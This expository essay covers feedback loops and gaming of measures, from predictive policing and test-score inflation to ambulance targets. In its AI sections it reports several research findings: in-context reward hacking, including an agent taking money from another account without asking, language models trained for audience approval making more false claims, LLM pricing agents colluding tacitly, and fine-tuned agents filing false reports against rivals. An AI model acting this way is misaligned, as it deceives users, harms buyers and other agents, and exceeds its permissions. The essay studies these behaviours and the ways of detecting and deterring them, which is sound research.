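Police departments have used software that predicts crime from past records and sends patrols where the predictions are highest. Patrols find crime only where they go, and what they find is added to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this process as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. A planner aims to divide patrols in proportion to crime. Each day the planner draws a ball, sends the only officer to the area of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the planner adds another ball of the same colour.

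When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles, but not necessarily at one half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. A few early discoveries in one area bring more patrols there, and those patrols find more crime, so the planner never learns that the areas have the same crime rate.

If an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. An urn that starts with one ball for each area and grows at its average rates will contain about 35 billion balls before 90 per cent of them belong to the second area. For areas this similar, early luck matters far more in practice than the runaway effect.

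Patrols concentrate in one district faster when the difference in crime rates is larger or when the system forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate and giving each record a 1 per cent chance of being deleted every round. The district with the higher rate should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

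Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues stress that such reports don't remove the error, but by their formula, giving residents' reports and officers' discoveries equal weight would send the busier Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols, only 3 points too many. That result assumes residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that residents don't.

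Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop in predictive policing by discarding each area's crime records in proportion to its share of patrols. Suppose two equally dangerous areas get 90 and 10 visits, and officers find crime on a tenth of visits. The records then show nine crimes in one area and one in the other. Discarding 90 per cent of the first area's records and 10 per cent of the second's leaves an average of 0.9 for each. Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to the input of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without altering the program. Over 300 simulated years, its predictions varied around the correct rates instead of fluctuating wildly, though they remained noisy. The filter works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search one neighbourhood's residents more thoroughly, the filtered records will still contain that bias.

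Nobody in this model falsifies a record or changes their conduct to suit the rule. A tax office that chose whom to audit based on past audits could fall into the same loop even if its inspectors were honest.

### Programs that change their own future data

A learning program, unlike a patrol planner, might gain from distorting its records. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommendation system that its developer judges by how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The developer intends the system to learn what users like, but it could also score well by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict, which is steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense.

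The paper uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a program causes in its own data. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the program behaves as though the incentive didn't exist. For example, a program trained only on immediate clicks gains nothing from changing what users will click next month. But a change in the training method can reveal the incentive. If the developer runs several versions for a year and keeps the most accurate, that version may be the one that made its users most predictable, even though no version was trained to look beyond the next click. Developers who control which incentives a training method reveals can discourage a broad class of manipulation without foreseeing each instance.

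Language models can enter a feedback loop without further training. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that writes Twitter posts to attract attention. If it reads its previous posts before writing the next one, it can make each more controversial than the last, which increases both engagement and toxicity. Only the model's input changes, while its weights stay the same. Pan and colleagues call this output-refinement. In policy-refinement, the model changes its approach to the task. For example, an agent might respond to a failed payment by taking money from another account without asking.

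Pan and colleagues observed these loops by placing models in simulated text environments with a task and feedback. A test that asks for one post at a time would miss the problem, because the first post may be harmless. They report in their conference slides that neither better prompts nor larger models solved it. Another early experiment, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found that GPT-4o could learn to game a task's specification just by reflecting on its earlier attempts. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are weak evidence of how often current systems do this, but they do show that a system can adapt to a proxy after its developer has finished training it.

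### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pitches for electronics products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items, and a model wrote two versions of the text for each item. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared the versions and commented on them.

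Training then made the model more likely to produce the version that the majority preferred. In one of the two training methods, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model competed with its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would be a tie.

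| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

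Success and false claims rose together in five of the six rows. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported "at least 78" to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also became more common, rising from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen. These changes occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Llama's social media posts were an exception, becoming both more popular and more accurate.

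Some of the paper's headline figures combine results from different models, which makes the trade-off look simpler than it was. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales and the 14 per cent rise in deception come from Llama models trained with different methods. The model that gained 6.3 points had 5.7 per cent more deception, and the one with 14 per cent more deception gained 5.9 points. The elections figures also mix two models. Only the social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, come from a single trained model.

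Some of the percentage increases are also based on very few cases. The 14 per cent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o graded the untrained model's pitches three times, the share it marked as misleading ranged from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent, a wider gap than the supposed effect of training. Qwen's social media result is much firmer, because disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49 and the three gradings after training were nearly identical. Repeated grading still can't show how much the result would vary if El and Zou trained the model again.

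Simulated audiences are the other main weakness. They saw only the competing messages, so they couldn't check a claim against the product or the news article. They also couldn't return a disappointing purchase or stop trusting a seller. El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). That is close to the simulated 55.9 per cent, which suggests that the simulation measures a sales pitch's appeal fairly well, but it doesn't show that false claims caused the preference. A researcher could test this by removing the false claims from the winning pitches and repeating the comparisons.

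The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by age, sex, education, location and income instead of a biography. The models again became more persuasive. Populism rose by an average of 19.3 per cent and sales misrepresentation by an average of 18 per cent, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

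The experiment also covers only one round of the loop, because El and Zou did not retrain the models on new messages from the trained versions. Suppose 2 per cent of messages are deceptive, a deceptive message beats an honest one 70 per cent of the time, and each new model reproduces the share of deception among the winning messages. That share is 2.8 per cent after one round and about 41 per cent after ten. A small effect in a single round could therefore become large at a firm that retrains every month. But if customers learn to distrust the seller's claims, deceptive messages will win less often and their share will grow more slowly.

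### Retraining on a model's own output

A milder version of this loop reached a released product. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts how several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI had created a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, and it scored answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* explains that training applied these rewards only to the Nerdy personality. The habit spread further because OpenAI reused model-written answers as examples in later fine-tuning, and later models learned to imitate them.

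The arithmetic resembles that of the yearly target. Suppose 0.1 per cent of human-written examples mention goblins, and each new model mentions them 1.5 times as often as its training examples do. If the previous model wrote 30 per cent of those examples, each extra mention in its output adds only 0.45 of a mention to the next model's output, and the rate settles at about 0.19 per cent. If it wrote 80 per cent, each extra mention adds 1.2, and the rate keeps rising. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a more general result that training models on their own output also converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

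People's reactions to a deployed system can also create a feedback loop. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from radiology. Doctors who rely on diagnostic software lose practice and catch fewer of its mistakes. The software then learns from their confirmations of its own suggestions.

Some invented figures show why the hospital might not notice. Suppose the software finds 90 of every 100 tumours. If doctors independently catch 6 of the 10 it missed, the records contain 96 tumours and the software appears to find 94 per cent of them. If doctors are out of practice and catch only 2, the records contain 92 and the software appears to find 98 per cent. Its measured performance improves, though it finds no more tumours, because the doctors miss more. Trivedi and colleagues argue for this scenario but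 offer no measurements, so how quickly doctors would lose these skills remains an empirical question.

### What a loop corrupts

These loops call for different remedies, depending on whether they corrupt behaviour, data or the rule-maker's beliefs.

| What the loop corrupts | Example | What can remain sound | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Crews pushed to exhaustion by a rising target | The records of what people did | Changing the reward, or how the rule responds to results |
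| Data | Crime records that follow the patrols | The conduct that the records describe | Reweighting the records, or sampling at random |
| The rule-maker's beliefs | A target of 20 that looks better than 18 | Both the conduct and the records | Trying a different rule |

Better measurement doesn't repair a feedback loop that corrupts behaviour. The ministry could count every call perfectly and still drive its crews to 60 a week. Other examples are the cycle of loopholes and patches and El and Zou's sales models. In both, whatever succeeded under the last version of the rule or the model shapes what agents do next.

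A feedback loop can corrupt data without changing how agents behave. If the ministry inspected only the ambulance stations where it had found faults before, it would keep finding faults there and learn nothing about the rest. Punishing the inspected stations more heavily would be unfair and would leave the records just as skewed. Inspecting a few stations at random would start to correct the records.

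When only the rule-maker's beliefs are wrong, its records accurately describe how people behave under the present rule, but it mistakenly uses them to judge a different rule. After ten years of an eight-minute limit, the ministry's services will have arranged their stations and rosters to suit it. Their records could make a ten-minute limit look wasteful even if it would save more lives once services had reorganised around it. More records collected under the eight-minute limit would only make the ministry more confident that the longer limit is wasteful.

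One loop can cause all three kinds of damage. In the radiology example, doctors look less carefully, the tumours they miss never enter the records, and the hospital concludes that its software has improved. Reweighting can't restore tumours that nobody recorded. The hospital would need some doctors to read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's suggestions, and those doctors would need enough regular practice to find what the software misses. In what Wang and Huang call the Campbell regime, the agent makes its own work harder to evaluate, so even an independent reader may be misled.

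## Collusion among learning agents under market rules

A ministry can discourage an ambulance service from holding back by basing its target on other services' results, but this fails if the services hold back together. Suppose two services could each reach 85 per cent of calls in time, and each one's target is the other's latest result. If both stop at 80, each keeps the other's target at 80. Sellers in a market can help each other in much the same way, because each earns more when the others keep their prices high.

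### Why a ban on agreements misses some collusion

Competition law aims to let buyers benefit from rivalry between sellers. Courts can't easily work out what a competitive price would have been, so they mostly punish a proxy, agreements between competitors, which leave evidence such as emails and records of meetings. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high without an agreement, because each owner knows the other would match any cut within hours. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is usually lawful because banning it would mean ordering each owner to ignore the other's displayed prices.

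Software that learns from profits could make tacit collusion more common. If two firms' programs adjust prices by trial and error and both end up charging too much, the firms have made no agreement, and an investigator will find no messages. This is a loophole, even though neither firm looked for one. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) quotes the economist Timo Klein's warning that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute, because a business may not know what strategy its software has learned. It also quotes Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But even a firm that fully understands its software may still have made no agreement.

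### How patient the firms must be

Suppose two firms each earn 10 a period while both charge a high price. A firm that undercuts the other earns 18 for one period, and a price war then leaves each firm with 4 in every later period. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − γ) today, and undercutting is worth 18 + 4γ/(1 − γ). High prices hold if

10/(1 − γ) ≥ 18 + 4γ/(1 − γ).

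Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14γ, so γ must be at least 8/14, or about 0.57. At γ = 0.5, keeping the price high is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 22, so the firms compete. At γ = 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 54, so neither firm undercuts.

This calculation assumes that each firm charges the high price until one of them undercuts it, and the competitive price forever after, a strategy James Friedman analysed in 1971. The threat is credible because a firm whose competitor charges the competitive price can do no better than charge it too. Shorter price wars deter undercutting only if firms are more patient. If the war lasts two periods before prices recover, γ must be at least 0.76. A one-period war never deters undercutting, because a firm gains 8 by undercutting and loses only 6 in the war.

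The length of a period also matters. A firm with a discount factor of 0.5 over a year is too impatient to collude if prices change once a year. If prices change every month, its discount factor per period is about 0.94, which is more than enough. Software that responds to a price cut within hours can therefore make collusion easier even if it has learned nothing. But patience only makes high prices possible. Two very patient firms could also charge the competitive price forever, and the formula doesn't determine which outcome they will reach.

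### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple learning programs can reach high prices by themselves. Their simulated market has two firms, each with a unit cost of 1. If the firms compete, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223 a period. If they act as a single monopolist, each charges about 1.92 and earns 0.338. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price as profitably as possible earns about 0.412 for one period, so by the formula above, collusion at that price requires a γ of at least about 0.39, and the programs had a γ of 0.95.

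The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program chose among 15 prices based only on the two prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, it kept an estimate of the total discounted profit that would follow. After each period, it moved the estimate it had just used 15 per cent of the way towards the profit it received plus 0.95 times the highest estimate for the new situation. At first it often picked prices at random, but over time it settled on whichever price had the highest estimate.

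After training, the programs earned 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price, and over the following periods both prices returned to their earlier level. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then forgive it. The amount of collusion also depended on the discount factor, as expected if the prospect of later punishment keeps prices high. The researchers later cited this as evidence that the collusion was genuine.

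### Slow training and doubtful punishments

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, they trained each pair of programs for two million periods, which is nearly four years at one price change a minute. According to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), such long training makes Q-learning too slow to learn in a live market, although the paper also cites a finding that 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning.

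A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face a competitor it had not trained against. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing programs from separate training runs. The share of extra profit the programs captured fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. It recovered only partly, and that took tens of thousands more periods.

Whether programs collude also depends on the algorithm. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a test where a faster-learning program exploited a Q-learning program instead of colluding with it. John Asker and colleagues found that prices fall to the competitive level if programs that ignore the future also update their estimates for the prices they did not charge. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer algorithm that can set any price instead of choosing from a short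 list. In the successful simulations, the programs rewarded and punished each other in ways that discouraged undercutting. Collusion is therefore not limited to Q-learning, but these studies don't show how often the software that firms use would learn to collude.

A more basic doubt is whether the programs collude at all or simply learn badly. A program that has never tried the right price cut can't learn that it would raise its profit. Karsten Hansen and colleagues found high prices even among programs that had no means of punishing rivals.

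Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of pricing programs, switched off learning, and tested how each pair responded to forced price changes. On average, prices were two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. After a forced undercut by one program, the other cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier pattern, as in the original experiment. But the other program also cut its price in 960 pairs after a forced increase to the monopoly price, which is hard to explain as punishment. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. A return to high prices after an undercut is therefore weak evidence of why the programs keep prices high.

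Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable way to deviate against each trained program. Undercutting for one period lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best sequence of prices raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The programs' responses deterred the obvious undercut, and prices stayed high because neither program had found the more profitable sequence. Calvano and colleagues had reported that in about half of their runs neither program could gain by deviating from the prices the two had settled on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that figure, but they used a different measure and a slightly different training procedure, and found that at least one program could gain in 1,023 of their 1,024 pairs.

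Buyers pay too much in either case, but the remedies differ. If high prices come from a convention that only one pair of programs shares, replacing one program should break it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs, prices fell to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. However, the programs could not learn in this test, and the original experiment suggests that programs that keep learning would slowly rebuild some of the coordination.

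### Language models as price-setters

Language models don't need the long training period, because their developers have already trained them on a great deal of text. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in Calvano's market. Each copy received its costs, the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The copies couldn't message each other, and neither was told that its competitor was a program.

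The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, both asking for the highest possible profit in the long run. The first added a reminder not to undermine profitability. The second pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Each version was tested in 21 runs of 300 periods, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the first version and reached about 55 per cent of the possible gain under the second. Neither version suggests cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars, so an official who inspected the instructions would probably find nothing to object to.

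The problem persisted when the researchers repeated the test in February 2026 with the newer GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the firms captured about 43 per cent of the possible gain.

The models' notes offer some evidence of why they avoid low prices. Of about 88,000 sentences in their plans, only 239 mentioned price wars, but 221 of these were about avoiding them. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier period, replaced the model's plan with one of them, and erased its other notes. The next price rose by an average of 0.039, or about 9 per cent of the gap between competition and monopoly. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain both the rise and the fall, so the inserted sentences probably influenced the price.

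The evidence for punishment is weaker. Under the first version of the instructions, when a competitor cut its price by 0.10, the model cut its next price by only about 0.01 on average. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments. At prices near 1.80, though, a firm that cut its price by 0.10 for one period would gain nearly three times as much as it would later lose from this response. The average may include a few severe responses, but the models may also be trying to avoid price wars that their competitors would never start.

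Fish and colleagues tried to make the models care less about the future by changing the second version to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but the average price stayed at 1.69. They suggest that mentioning the future may have made the models think about it more. A simpler explanation is that the instruction was too mild, because a firm with a γ of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and collusion in this market becomes unprofitable only when γ is below about 0.39.

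All these models could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business run by Andon Labs, in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found similar risks in simulated auctions. Messages between models can serve as evidence for enforcing a ban on agreements, provided that firms keep them and investigators can read them.

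### A written prohibition against automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether a rule-maker could restrain such models without proving an agreement. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms, each run by a language model, could each make two products. The danger in this market is that each firm takes one product and leaves the other to its competitor.

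In the experiment that they set out to replicate, two firms can earn more by dividing the market than by competing. The price of each of the two products is 100 minus half the total quantity of that product. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If they compete in both products, the price of each is 63.33 and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and acts as a monopolist, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

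The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each. In the first, no rule restrained the models. In the second, their instructions prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output. In the third, a program checked public data on production against fixed thresholds, applied published sanctions, and recorded each decision in a log that nobody could alter. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and finally a temporary suspension. It could recover its standing by diversifying its production.

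| Outcome | No rule | Written prohibition | Logged rules and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini scored worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Written rules can work better in other settings. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports a task about delegating confidential files, with no violations in 384 episodes under a detailed written rule and 46 violations with no rule.

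Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain that a sanction deters collusion when its probability multiplied by its size is at least as large as the extra profit from collusion. In the example above, dividing the market adds 356 in profit each round. A fine of 35 per cent costs a firm 630, so it deters the firm if the chance of a fine in each round is at least about 56 per cent. For a fine of 100 per cent, the chance must be at least about 20 per cent. If a court can fine firms only for an agreement and they have made none, the chance is zero, so no fine is large enough to deter them.

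The models still triggered sanctions even when they knew about them. The system issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. Every round, the system also told each firm its current status and how to recover, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice or the public log.

The more serious weakness is that the collusion score uses the same two measures that trigger sanctions: how far a single firm dominates each product and how far each firm specialises. Neither measures what buyers pay. Suppose demand and costs are the same and each firm makes 73.33 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Buyers pay the competitive price of 63.33 and no firm wastes money on expensive production, but the score indicates severe collusion. If each firm instead makes 30 units of both products, the score shows no evidence of collusion,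 even though the price is 70, the monopoly level, and each firm earns 1,500, which is still more than it would earn by competing. The system separately checks for firms whose quantities stay too similar, but firms could try to avoid that by varying their output a little.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds. The fall in profit doesn't show whether buyers benefited, because it may partly reflect the fines. Average prices would have provided a second measure, and no sanction depended on them.

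### When agents use the sanctions against each other

Many rule-makers can't monitor every agent, so they rely on agents to report one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this in three simulations, in which language models marketed products on social media, competed for chatbot users or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents in each group were "bad", meaning likely to break the rules. Some of these had been fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code, and others were prompted to compete ruthlessly. Any agent could report another, and the first version of the system immediately removed every reported agent.

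This gives agents a reason to file false reports. Suppose 16 marketing agents share 64 votes equally, so that each receives 4. Removing any one of them raises the others' average to about 4.3, whether or not it had broken a rule, and there is no penalty for a false report. In the social media and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

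In the fishing simulation, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. An agent that takes too many fish harms everyone who depends on the lake, so even a selfish competitor benefits from reporting the real offender. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed far more false reports, even in this setting.

A language model classified each agent as having broken a rule or not, and these classifications determined which reports counted as false. They matched those of a more expensive checker for 81 to 89 per cent of agents. The errors were mostly missed violations, so some of the reports counted as false were probably accurate. This is unlikely to explain why fine-tuned agents filed so many more of these reports than good agents did.

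Ye and Steinhardt then designed systems that are harder to abuse. These keep a reliability score for each agent and reduce it by larger amounts when false reports continue, so an honest mistake lowers the score only a little compared with a campaign of false reports. For the same share of bad agents removed, the best system removed half as many good agents as the first version, though no system was best in every simulation.

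Reports from competitors work best when breaking the rule hurts those competitors, as overfishing does. Price collusion hurts buyers and benefits all the sellers, so a seller's program gains little by reporting it. Competition authorities encourage people to report cartels by offering leniency to the first member who confesses, but a firm whose program has learned on its own to keep prices high has no agreement to confess to.

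## Detecting gaming from outcome data

Programs that collude without an agreement still leave evidence in their prices, and other kinds of gaming also leave evidence in outcomes. A rule-maker can look for it without inspecting an agent's software or records and without changing the rule. The tests require relatively few resources and are easy to repeat, but innocent causes can produce a positive result in every one of them.

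### Comparing a rewarded measure with an unrewarded one

An analyst can check for gaming by comparing the rewarded measure with a second, independent measure of the same aim that carries no reward. If an ambulance service really reaches patients sooner, surveyed patients should report shorter waits. The analyst needs results on both measures from two dates. To compare measures with different scales, the analyst divides each change in the average by that measure's standard deviation, which describes how widely individual results spread. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a rise from 50 to 53 is a gain of 0.3 standard deviations. A much larger gain on the rewarded measure than on the second is a reason to suspect gaming.

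In the 1990s Texas tested its pupils every year on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test of sampled pupils that had no consequences for schools.

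Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the TAAS, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Little of the NAEP gain was specific to Texas, because scores were rising nationally and only white pupils in Texas gained more than their national counterparts, by 0.08. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas improved much faster than the country as a whole, with NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43, although the TAAS gains were larger. A second measure can therefore confirm part of an improvement and cast doubt on the rest.

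The score gap between black and white pupils shrank on the TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP. By the end, the TAAS gap was about half the size of the NAEP gap.

Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the TAAS. School averages on these tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88) but hardly at all with average TAAS mathematics scores (−0.07 to 0.03). Among individual pupils, however, the correlations with TAAS mathematics scores were close to 0.5. Some schools coaching all their pupils for the TAAS could produce this pattern, since coaching can raise a school's average without changing the order of pupils within it. But the schools were not a representative sample, and with only 20 of them, a true correlation of 0.4 could appear as zero by chance.

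Kentucky had promised teachers money for better scores on its state test, KIRIS. White (1997) reported gains in every subject, the largest in reading and mathematics. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether pupils had really learned more. Klein and colleagues cite their work as evidence of inflated scores. The doubts also put the payments at risk of delay, as a draft report gave lawmakers advice that would make teachers wait at least two more years for the money (Education Week, 1998).

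It is hard to decide how large a difference should arouse suspicion. It must exceed sampling error, but some difference beyond that is normal because two tests never cover exactly the same material. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite two earlier studies in which state scores outpaced NAEP by an average of 0.08 over two years. In Texas fourth-grade reading, the two-year difference was about 0.09 for white pupils, which is close to that average, and up to 0.17 for others, which is about twice as large. But an average across states that all had reasons to inflate their scores may include a good deal of gaming, so results from before a reward began would make a better baseline.

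Changes in the curriculum can cause false alarms, because a state test may cover new material that NAEP leaves out. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, although Klein and colleagues point out that this shouldn't affect gains if effort stays the same from year to year. Comparing the two tests can also miss gaming, because both averages rise if schools keep more of their weakest pupils away from both.

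An analyst without a second test can look at how pupils did on individual questions. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, argued that the usual ways of validating a test are inadequate for gains made under pressure. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, explored a method based on differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal overall ability have different chances of answering a question correctly. Suppose pupils who score 30 out of 40 used to get 60 per cent of bar-chart questions right and now get 85 per cent. Their total is the same, so they must be doing worse on other questions, and their teachers may have drilled bar charts. A sensible change in the curriculum could produce the same result. The method would also miss coaching that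 helped equally with every question.

To defeat a second measure, an agent has to find out what it covers and prepare for that too. NAEP was hard to prepare for because each pupil answered only a sample of the questions and no school received a score. This design also means that NAEP can't show which schools inflated their results. Klein and colleagues suggested that states occasionally give outside tests to check the results of their own, a practice known as audit testing.

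### Counting results on each side of a limit

Where a rule has a sharp limit, data on the rewarded measure may be enough to reveal gaming. If the limit is on firm size, for example, the number of firms should change smoothly with size without the rule, so an excess of firms just under the limit and a shortage just over it are suspicious. Justin McCrary's 2008 test for such a jump estimates the density of cases at the limit separately from the data on each side, then checks whether the two estimates agree. Bunching methods use data further from the limit to predict what the distribution would have looked like without it. Emmanuel Saez used bunching in 2010 to measure how taxpayers respond where tax rates change, and Henrik Kleven reviewed the methods in 2016.

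Suppose firms with a turnover of £10 million or more must pay for an annual inspection. An analyst sorts firms by turnover into bins £100,000 wide and, based on neighbouring bins, expects 50 firms in the bin just under the limit and 50 in the bin just over it. The actual counts are 110 and 20, an excess of 60 below the limit and a gap of 30 above it. If firms' turnovers are independent, a count expected to be 50 typically varies by chance by about 7, the square root of 50. If the analyst flags differences of more than three times that amount, a count above 71 just under the limit or below 29 just over it would be flagged. Both counts are well outside these bounds.

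The difference between the 60 extra firms in the lower bin and the 30 missing from the upper bin matters as much as the jump, because even if every missing firm had moved to the lower bin, 30 of the extra firms would still be unexplained.

| Possible source of the other 30 | Further evidence to look for | Firms that avoided the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firms from further above the limit | Small gaps in several higher bins | 60 |
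| Fifteen larger firms that each split in two | Pairs with the same owner, and a gap near £20 million | 45 |
| Honest rounding of reported turnover | Similar peaks near £9 million and £11 million, where no rule applies | 30 |

The prediction of 50 could also be wrong. If firms from the neighbouring bins have moved too, those bins are a poor guide to what would have happened without the rule. The analyst should leave out a wider range around the limit and see whether the excess and the gap then balance. If they still don't, splitting or rounding becomes a more likely explanation.

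The ambulance example has a real counterpart in England, where ambulance services had a target to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002 this was a key target in the government's published star ratings, and chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that the number of services meeting the target rose from 3 of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05. In each of those years, only one service reached 75 per cent of its less urgent calls within eight minutes, which no target required. This contrast is weak evidence of gaming, because the categories were meant to put the most urgent patients first.

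The arrival times themselves are stronger evidence of gaming. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an investigation by the Commission for Health Improvement, a health service inspectorate, which found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times. In uncorrected records, the number of responses declined unevenly as times grew longer. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had entered times between eight and nine minutes as less than eight.

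Hospitals had a target to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and waiting times also peaked at that limit, though the peak was much smaller. Staff can cause such a peak without falsifying anything if they give priority to patients who are about to pass four hours. This may still be gaming if sicker patients wait longer as a result. Counting cases near the limit can't show whether staff changed the records or changed how they worked, and the two may need different remedies.

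A second measure of the same outcome can help detect gaming. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially kept waits within four hours for at least 90 per cent of patients, but only 69 per cent of surveyed patients reported waits that short. Two years later, the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure was 77. Waits probably did get shorter, since the survey figure rose by 8 points, but a large gap remained. Patients may have misremembered their waits. Some hospitals also kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and patients would naturally count that time as waiting.

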